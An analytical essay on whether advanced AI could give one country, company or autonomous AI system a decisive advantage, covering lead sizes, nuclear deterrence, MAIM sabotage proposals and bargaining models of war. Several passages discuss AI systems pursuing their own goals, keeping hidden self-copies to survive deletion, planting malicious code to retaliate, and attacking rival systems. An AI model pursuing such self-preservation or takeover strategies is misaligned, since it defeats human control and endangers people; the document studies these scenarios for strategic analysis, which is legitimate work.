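Davidson thinks it is possible, but much less likely, that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more machines, factories and other physical capital than everyone else together. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up with its AI, it could pass that total by doubling its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson estimated elsewhere that such capital might double about once a year at first, and at that rate the company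 would need almost nine years. He has since come to think that faster doubling is more plausible. At either rate, the company's own government could also try to stop it before it overtook the rest of the world.

### What could keep the others close

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the most direct case for a single winner. It argues that once AI does most of the work that limits the speed of AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest. The leader's advantage keeps growing until it is decisive, unless the leader loses control of its own AI or a laggard starts a war to stop the leader. If progress levels off before AI can automate the research, the paper treats the future as much harder to predict.

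The argument holds only if the leader can keep its discoveries secret. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, but it also warns that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American AI companies greatly improve their security. Some of the people Rendall and colleagues cite think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If a spy can copy the finished model as well as the methods behind it, a rival with enough chips to run the model could close a gap of several months in a day.

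Rivals can also learn a company's secrets without spying. Davidson's example is o1, a model OpenAI announced in 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. The announcement included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with, and Davidson believes that this alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Rivals can buy access to a company's AI and train their own models on its answers, or buy its robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

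This could change when AI systems do the research themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would then become rare, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a team of AIs only. The commenter also expected a leader to become much harder to hack, and thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This seems plausible for research inside one data centre, but less so for anything the leader has to build or sell outside it. The argument also assumes that the AI systems will be loyal.

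Manufacturing is probably a greater obstacle than secrecy. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, which would then build the next generation, also in Germany. The United States could end up with the best AI while others owned much of the new machinery. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics of very fast economic growth similarly argue that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and implementation.

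A lead can last despite espionage. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but did not test its own bomb until 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That four-year lead was much longer than the gaps between today's leading AI developers.

### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, took about 3 months on average to match the best closed model.

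In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a lag of 7 months and a defence time of 1 month would give the leader 8 months for its attack. But Epoch's figures compare AI systems' test results, while the lag in the model is the time between the takeoffs of two systems that pursue their own goals. A follower can match the leader's test results by imitating its systems and still lack the chips or skilled staff to make the next advance. The American share of the world's AI computing power was about five times China's in 2025, a much larger difference than one would expect from a 7-month lag.

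American AI companies have often overtaken one another. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place from OpenAI's GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and a year later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. A company that expects its lead to become permanent needs a reason to think this pattern will stop. One possible reason is that the companies have so far relied mostly on people and ideas that move between them, and soon will not.

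Public tests can also miss a lead altogether, because they cover only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months the public could not see how far the company had got. Such delays distort the measured gap between developers only when they differ in length. If a leader holds its models back for 7 months and its rival for 2, the true gap is 5 months longer than it looks. At a doubling time of 4 months, those 5 months multiply the leader's advantage by 2.4, and at a doubling time of 1 month, by 32. A developer could hide its lead when it mattered most by keeping its best model for its own research or giving it only to selected customers.

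Smaller countries may not need to build the most advanced AI to become important. Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2026 that the AI industry could become multipolar, because governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers and are spending heavily on defence. It thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the races to spread AI through the economy and find uses for it than in the race to build the most advanced AI. That would give the world more companies and suppliers, but if superintelligence turned out to be decisive, it would not create more powers of comparable strength, since a country with excellent AI for its tractors and drones could still be helpless against a superintelligence.

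### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The 16-fold gap appears only if AI research accelerates inside the leading project. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing the early stages of this, because AI agents that write code now play a crucial part in AI engineering. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini. This shortened the training by 1 per cent, which is too small a gain to give anyone a decisive lead.

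Agents have taken on much more of the work since then, but it is hard to tell how much faster the research has become. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds them up.

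The share of the work that AI does can also mislead. If AI did 80 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go five times as fast. Improving the AI would not speed it up further until AI took over some of the remaining work. In AI research, that work might include waiting for large experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

We also do not know whether the process would sustain itself. Suppose that doubling the research ability of AI leads to discoveries that produce another 0.7 of a doubling, which in turn produces 0.49, and so on. Including the first, these add up to about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold improvement, and then the process stops. A laggard that went through the same process a few months later would end up at about the same level. If each doubling produced more than one further doubling, progress would keep accelerating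 until something else stopped it, and the laggard would fall further behind. The actual number for AI research is unknown, and it may start above one and fall below it as the easier discoveries run out.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Such acceleration could produce one winner or several, depending on how much of it the rivals shared.

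### One winner or many

RAND, an American research organisation, has written scenarios for how artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people, might change the world order. It focuses on the largest possible effects, which it calls "perhaps unlikely but significant", so its scenarios are not forecasts. They differ in how centralised AI development is, which also affects the size of a lead. A government that put its country's best researchers and most of its chips into one secret project would leak less and make more of its progress in-house, which is close to what Kokotajlo thought a decisive advantage required. If many companies in several countries kept selling their models and hiring each other's staff, the lags between them would probably stay short.

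Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects many comparably powerful systems because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and the gaps between competitors are narrow. Narrow gaps alone prove little, since a 7-month gap that is harmless at today's pace could be enormous if progress accelerates. The diminishing returns and hardware limits are reasons to expect the gaps to stay narrow.

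Davidson takes nearly the opposite view in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*. He writes that superintelligence will probably come from American companies and could leave the United States with, say, 99 per cent of world output, while countries such as Britain and Japan would by default fall far behind. He is more confident here than in his essay for Forethought, in which a country could get that far only by working hard to keep its technology from spreading. Even so, he thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will develop superintelligence first.

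Present evidence does not strongly favour either forecast. The measured gaps are months long, and a lead of months would be decisive only if an attack were also fast. An attack through software might take days or weeks, so of the three kinds of party, several AI systems acting for themselves would be the most likely to end up with a single winner. Defeating a country would usually require manufacturing weapons and robots first, which would give the attacker's rivals time to copy the technology or form an alliance.

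## Whether a weaker party could still deter a stronger one

A country far behind its rivals can still be safe if it can do terrible damage to an attacker. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but the United States has not invaded it, and American pressure did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons.

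### Why wealth counts for less between nuclear powers

Before nuclear weapons, a country that wanted to destroy its enemy's cities usually had to defeat the enemy's army first. Armies cost money, so a rich and populous country could expect to get its way with a small, poor one. Nuclear missiles can reach cities without a battle. If a country has a *second-strike capability*, meaning it can survive a first attack and still retaliate with devastating force, a richer enemy could lose its own cities even if it had ten times as many tanks and warheads.

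Fearon compares a conflict between ordinary armies to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

Suppose that, compared with backing down, winning a dispute with North Korea is a gain of 10 for the United States and a nuclear war is a loss of 90. The United States should then accept a risk of nuclear war of at most 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10 per cent. If the dispute threatens Kim Jong Un's hold on power, winning might be a gain of 90 for him, and if he would also lose 90 in a nuclear war, he would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. The size of the two armies does not affect these limits. Wealth matters only if it can reduce the harm from nuclear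 war. If missile defences cut the American loss from 90 to 30, for example, the United States could accept a risk of up to 25 per cent.

Nuclear deterrence has limits. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. A country with far better AI might therefore win one proxy war after another without invading a nuclear power. They expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. Countries without nuclear weapons would have this protection only if an ally provided it, and companies have only the protection their governments give them.

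### Finding the hidden weapons

On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy doubted that AI could reliably end nuclear deterrence by finding and destroying all of the other side's weapons, cutting off the people who give the orders, or shooting down the missiles. Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House, and Winter-Levy is at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute.

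Aschenbrenner is more confident. According to Goldstein and Salib, he expects superintelligent systems to use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also warns that AI could upset the balance of power between states. In a later essay with Adam Khoja, Hendrycks explained that he worries less about any particular weapon than about a state that can invent and build new ones much faster than anyone else.

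That claim is hard to test because nobody can list weapons that nobody has thought of. Fearon complains that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, we have already assumed that every defence fails. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it calculate the chance of success of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse.

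Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks almost all radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that some have collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and from satellites that detect wakes on the surface. But the submarines' owner could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

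Lorries that carry missiles look easier for AI to find. China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train on, and American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than human analysts can examine. AI would only have to shrink the area that the attacker has to bombard, not locate each launcher exactly. But a country can counter this cheaply, and without advanced AI, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud.

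An attacker also has to destroy every weapon at nearly the same time. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it would have a one-in-ten chance of failing and losing cities. The chances are probably not independent, since one good type of decoy could fool the sensors everywhere.

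Edward Geist of RAND, whose 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* is Fearon's main technical source, makes the stronger claim that combining so much sensor data may be computationally intractable, so that no computer, however advanced, could do it well enough. Winter-Levy would not go that far, and his caution seems right, because problems that are intractable in the worst case often have good approximate solutions. But a good approximation may not be enough for an attacker, since a single submarine it misses can carry as many as 200 warheads.

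### Disabling command systems

An attacker might prevent anyone from ordering the use of the weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way AI could make command systems more vulnerable, though he finds this danger very hard to assess. The weapons are poor targets for hackers. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons are not networked and can run on 1950s technology, but that the systems that transmit launch orders may have flaws.

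To exploit those flaws, an attacker would have to get into the network and stay there, and the defender might treat any intruder it found as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker could practise only on a model of the network, built from whatever its spies had learned. Success would probably be temporary, as Fearon observes, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored communications.

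Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would automatically launch a nuclear strike if an attack endangered its command system. Attacking that system to prevent a launch might therefore cause one.

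Fearon admits he has no answer if AI learns to brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be far from our biggest problem. This is a weaker part of his argument, because an attacker would not need to control everyone. A few well-placed officers who delayed orders for an hour might help the attacker a great deal, and intelligence agencies have recruited such people without AI.

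### Missile defence

A missile travels between Russia and the United States in under half an hour, at about 20 times the speed of sound. A defence has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles, separate the warheads from the decoys, and hit them. AI could help with most of this, and might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors. But decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

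Even a perfect missile defense would stop only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and explode near a port. Fearon adds that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already hidden drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields. A superintelligence might detect all such smuggling, but a government that relied on this would be taking an enormous risk.

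### How much depends on speed

All these countermeasures take time. Fearon repeats a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy ship could hunt them. But the lake is in the middle of Siberia, so Russia would first have to build or reassemble the submarines on its shore.

Winter-Levy therefore compares how quickly AI gives one side an advantage with how quickly the other adapts. From the 1960s to the 1980s the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, and the American navy became quite good at tracking its submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all. AI could give one side such an advantage with less warning. Other countries would notice if the United States covered the sea floor with sensors or built thousands of interceptors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing the satellite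 images it already collects. On this reasoning, mobile launchers, which satellites can photograph, are more exposed to a surprise than submarines.

The attacker's leaders would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling an American president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to risk American cities on a claim that nobody could test. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union after 1945 even when it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack.

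Strategists disagree about whether a first strike would be useful if it destroyed most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could give the stronger side more coercive power without making a perfect first strike possible, just as expecting to lose less in a war raised the American bid in the auction.

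Fearon seems right that AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm another that is paying attention. His case is weakest if AI progresses so fast that a country learns its weapons are vulnerable only when it is too late to move them.

### The dangers of restoring deterrence

A country that fears for its deterrent will probably try to restore it, and Fearon warns that the attempt could be dangerous as well as expensive. If it makes its missile launchers drive faster to avoid detection, they will have more accidents. If it expects an attack on its leaders, it may let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or automate the launch, and either would make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely. A country worried about hackers could program its missiles before launch and cut off all later communication, but then it could not correct a mistake.

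Goldstein and Salib describe how a country that could no longer hit its enemies might hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons somewhere remote and threaten to detonate it all at once. If the explosions caused a nuclear winter, missile defences would not protect the country's enemies from it.

Much of this could happen even if AI never threatened the weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. But confusion might also make leaders more careful. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the American military academy, expects AI to help states deceive each other as well as find each other's weapons. It thinks the resulting uncertainty could encourage arms races but also make a first strike less tempting, because an attacker could never be sure it had found the real weapons.

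### Threatening the AI project itself

Ordinary nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to act earlier, before a rival becomes too powerful to deter. Their proposal is called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, move to overt cyberattacks if those failed, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort.

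The argument is partly a prediction, which *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, breaks into three steps: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China will therefore sabotage American projects or threaten to; and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Someone could accept this forecast without thinking that governments should encourage what it describes. Hendrycks and his co-authors defend both the forecast and a policy of encouraging it.

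A state can carry out the policy only if it can see what its rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that it can. Satellites can detect data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough in AI research is harder to detect than the Soviet Union's first atomic test was, because it leaves nothing like the radioactive particles that American and British aircraft collected on paper filters after the test.

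Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China bought a large number of chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If the United States waited for better evidence, it might act too late. Arnold fears that each side would know this and feel pressure to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks would reduce them. That is a fair answer to the danger of missing a breakthrough. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, which would make it easier for a frightened government to act on a false alarm.

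States would also have to know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the trigger be *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out with full autonomy. David Abecassis objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that a vague threshold can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no one has tested that threshold.

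Even slow recursion may be a poor threshold, because AI systems take over research gradually. A laboratory could keep a few people to approve the results and claim that its research was not fully autonomous. *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that rivals can detect some stage of progress at which stopping the project still works. The paper comes from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

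Finally, the threat must be frightening enough to deter without starting a general war. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND argue that the threat may not deter at all, because a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a state gains 100 from superintelligence, loses 10 if an attempt fails, and has rivals who stop 80 per cent of attempts. On average an attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10, or 12, so the state should try. Its rivals would have to raise the loss from a failed attempt above 25 to deter it.

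Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even when it doesn't deter, since it slows the project and forces its owner to spend money on protection. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence by retaliation fails if the victim cannot identify the attacker, but sabotage can stop a project even if no one knows who did it.

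A harder problem is how violent the sabotage would have to be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that important AI projects will probably become much better protected against hackers. If other forms of sabotage also stopped working, the only remaining threat would be to bomb the data centres, and a crisis could escalate very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals have less reason to try one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative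 to threatening preventive war.

If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the case for MAIM is weaker than it looks. China would keep its second-strike capability even if the United States had superintelligence, so it would have less reason to risk a war to stop the United States from building it. China would also have to consider that bombing a data centre in Texas means bombing a nuclear power. If Fearon is wrong, and American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China would have a much stronger motive for sabotage. MAIM seems most likely to work if governments expect superintelligence to end nuclear deterrence eventually, but still trust it to keep sabotage from becoming war.

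### What happens when both sides invest more

Outside the nuclear case, a weaker party's safety depends more on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this balance can change simply because both sides invest more. As in the earlier example of a system with ten flaws, the extra investment can help the attacker at first and the defender later.

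In a simple model, a border has 100 crossing points. Each defending unit closes one, and each attacking unit picks one at random and gets through if it is open. Both sides always have the same number of units.

| Units on each side | Crossing points still open | Attacking units that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The attack gets more dangerous as each side grows from 10 units to 50, then weakens, and fails completely at 100 units each. In this example, once the defender has closed every crossing, an attacker with 1,000 units does no better than one with 100. This is unrealistic for armies, since a large force can overwhelm a small garrison, but more realistic for software, because even a thousand attackers cannot use a properly repaired flaw. A weaker party would then only have to find and repair all of its own flaws,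 rather than match its rival.

But the number of crossing points can grow. If new software added another 100, 100 defending units could cover only half of the points, and 50 of the 100 attacking units would get through. AI that writes code quickly could add flaws as fast as other AI removes them.

Evidence from 2025 showed AI helping both attackers and defenders. In August, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded.

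AI systems have improved at both tasks since then, so neither case shows how capable they are now. The contest does suggest one advantage for defenders, who can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. A repair to shared software also protects poor and rich countries alike, but each country has to install it, and a power station may run the same old equipment for decades. A leader in AI could find a flaw and do a lot of damage before everyone else fixes it.

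Fearon expects AI to favour the defender in ordinary land war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and drones make them easier to hit. Cyberattacks might also make leaders less willing to start complicated operations, since they could not be sure their own systems would work. He makes an exception, important for weaker parties, for a side that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's. That side might win quickly, at least until the enemy recovered.

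### Deterring AI systems that can copy themselves

An AI system acting for itself would have no cities to lose, but it would still need chips and electricity and, for some time, people to repair its machines. Its goals might also depend on things in the outside world that a rival could damage. A rival could threaten any of these, but whether the threat worked would depend on what the system was trying to achieve.

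A system that planned to run factories for decades would have a lot to lose from a war, but one whose only goal was to finish a task this week would have little reason to care about retaliation next month. Some systems might even accept their own destruction if another copy would carry on pursuing the same goals. Few national leaders are like that. Deterrence works on Kim Jong Un partly because he wants to stay alive and in power.

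Copies would also make a system harder to eliminate. If it had 50 hidden copies and an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, at least one would survive 92 per cent of the time. However, identical copies have the same flaws, so a single cyberattack might disable all the copies connected to a network. Copies stored offline would be safe from that, but they could do nothing until somebody loaded them onto suitable computers.

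Survival alone does not give an AI system a second-strike capability. A submarine that survives an attack still has its missiles, but a copy of an AI system on a hidden disk has no weapons and no computing power. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that such facilities are difficult to put underground because of their size and heat. A rival might therefore be able to take away most of a system's power even if it could not destroy the system completely. To retaliate, the system would need something else that survived the attack, such as malicious code already planted in its rival's computers or an ally willing to act on its behalf.

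To be deterred, the rival would also have to know before attacking that the weaker system could retaliate. Other countries know roughly how many missile submarines the United States has, but not where they are. An AI system would similarly have to convince its rivals that it had hidden copies and the means to retaliate, without helping them find either. They might not believe it, since a system with no hidden copies would have reason to make the same claim.

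A system that attacked could never be sure it had eliminated its rival. That uncertainty might deter it from attacking. It might instead decide to monitor every computer in the world for signs of its rival, which would require something close to the singleton that Bostrom described.

The states in which AI systems run could give them some protection. If a system based in China bombed a data centre in Virginia to destroy a rival, it would also be attacking the United States, which could retaliate against China. American nuclear weapons would be much less useful for deterring a system from quietly deleting a rival that ran in the same building.

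## Why rivals fight when a deal would serve both

Deterrence works by threatening heavy losses, but countries have often fought wars that both sides knew would bring them. Suppose two countries fight over a province, thousands of people die, and the loser gives up half of it. Both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the same half without a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational governments from finding such deals in advance. Anarchy explains why nobody prevents a war, but not why the two sides fail to agree on a settlement that would leave both better off.

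### The deals that beat war

Suppose A and B want to divide a prize worth 1, such as a territory or a stock of chips. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*. War is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B, on average. In a peaceful settlement A gets a share *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. A prefers the settlement if *x* is more than *p* − *c*, and B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *c*, which means that *x* is less than *p* + *c*. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

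*p* − *c* < *x* < *p* + *c*

These settlements make up the *bargaining range*. If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. The width of the range, 0.2, equals what the two sides would lose in total by fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

This reasoning assumes that the rivals can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. An AI system might not fit either assumption. If its goal required control of every data centre, 60 per cent of them might be worth nothing to it, and it would rather take a 60 per cent chance of winning them all. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a deal better than war exists even then. The rivals could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance for A and 40 per cent for B, and have the same chances as in a war, without the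 damage. But if B loses the draw, it is supposed to hand over everything, and it could still fight and expect a payoff of 0.3. The obstacle is therefore that B cannot bind itself to accept the result.

Rational rivals can go to war because they disagree about how a war would turn out or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. If each side expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, A wants at least 0.7 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.6, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than their combined losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.3, and the combined losses are 0.2.

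Two perfectly rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war. Fearon therefore traced disagreements about those chances to private information, which one side has and the other lacks. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia saw no need for real concessions, and Japan went to war.

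Japan could not have convinced the Russians of its strength just by telling them, because a weak Japan would have made the same claim. It could have offered proof by explaining how it planned to win, but then the plan might have stopped working.

The same problem arises when rivals agree about their strength but not about how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose both know that *p* is 0.6, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would concede up to 0.7 in the first case and up to 0.9 in the second. A can safely demand 0.7. But if A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's costs are high, and expects 0.5 from war, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. A does better on average by demanding more and running a 40 per cent risk of war. B can say that its costs are low, but it would say so in either case, so A learns nothing.

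Since A is gambling, nobody can say in advance whether this dispute will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The model is more useful for judging what would make wars between AI systems more or less likely.

Actions are more convincing than words if a government that was bluffing would not take them. Governments mobilise troops, sign alliances and make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. But some of the most convincing actions can also start a war. In July 1914 a senior German official dismissed Russia's warnings over Serbia as bluster. By the time Britain gave a strong warning, Austria and Germany already found it hard to back down.

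In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects disagreement about strength to be especially likely in a war between AI systems and people. Several of his reasons apply equally to two AI systems. One is the gap between test scores and fighting ability. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, their plans are hard to discover by examining their inner workings, and there are no past wars of this kind to learn from.

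Some of his other reasons depend on one side being human. He thinks people may be overconfident because they see AI systems as docile tools, and he notes that nobody knows how well weapons designed to kill people would work against software. Two AI systems would be less likely to make those mistakes about each other. They might also reason more alike than a person and an AI do, especially if they were trained on much the same text, and so draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

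AI systems would still have a lot to hide, including better algorithms, which satellites cannot see. Cyberweapons worsen the problem Japan had, of proving its strength without giving it away, because an attack that relies on an unknown flaw stops working once the rival learns of the flaw and repairs it. A system that knew of 20 such flaws could reveal three as a sample, but its rival couldn't tell whether it had 17 more or none.

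### When one side is gaining strength

Rivals can also go to war when they agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose there are two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning in the first period but only a 0.1 chance in the second.

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3. To avoid war, the rising side can offer at most the whole first prize now, worth 1. In the later period, the rising side can set the terms. The declining side would then expect 0.1 − 0.1, or nothing, from a war, so it would have to accept a deal that gives it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining side, less than the 1.3 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

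If a court could enforce their agreements, both sides would do better. They could agree that the declining side gets 0.7 in each period. That would give the declining side 1.4 and the rising side 0.6, compared with the 1.3 and 0.5 they can expect from war. But without a court, the rising side has a strong incentive to break the agreement once it is stronger, and both know this from the start. As Fearon pointed out, the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack.

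It also doesn't matter much that the rising side sets the later terms. Even if it bargained badly, it would never accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. That leaves the declining side at most 0.2, or 1.2 over both periods, which is still less than 1.3. Powell argued more generally that bargaining can break down when the amount one side could secure by force grows by more than war would waste. Here that amount grows by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while war would waste only 0.2. A slower decline would not cause this breakdown. If the declining side still had an even chance of winning in the later period, it could hold out for 0.4 then, and peace could be worth 1.4 to it over both periods.

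Powell found the same mechanism in surprise attacks. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first, but only 0.45 if B does. If each side would lose 0.1 of the disputed prize's value by fighting, A will not settle for less than 0.65 of the prize and B will not concede more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone start many wars, since the powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. But a cyberattack that disabled a rival within an hour could give a much larger first-strike advantage than any army had in 1914.

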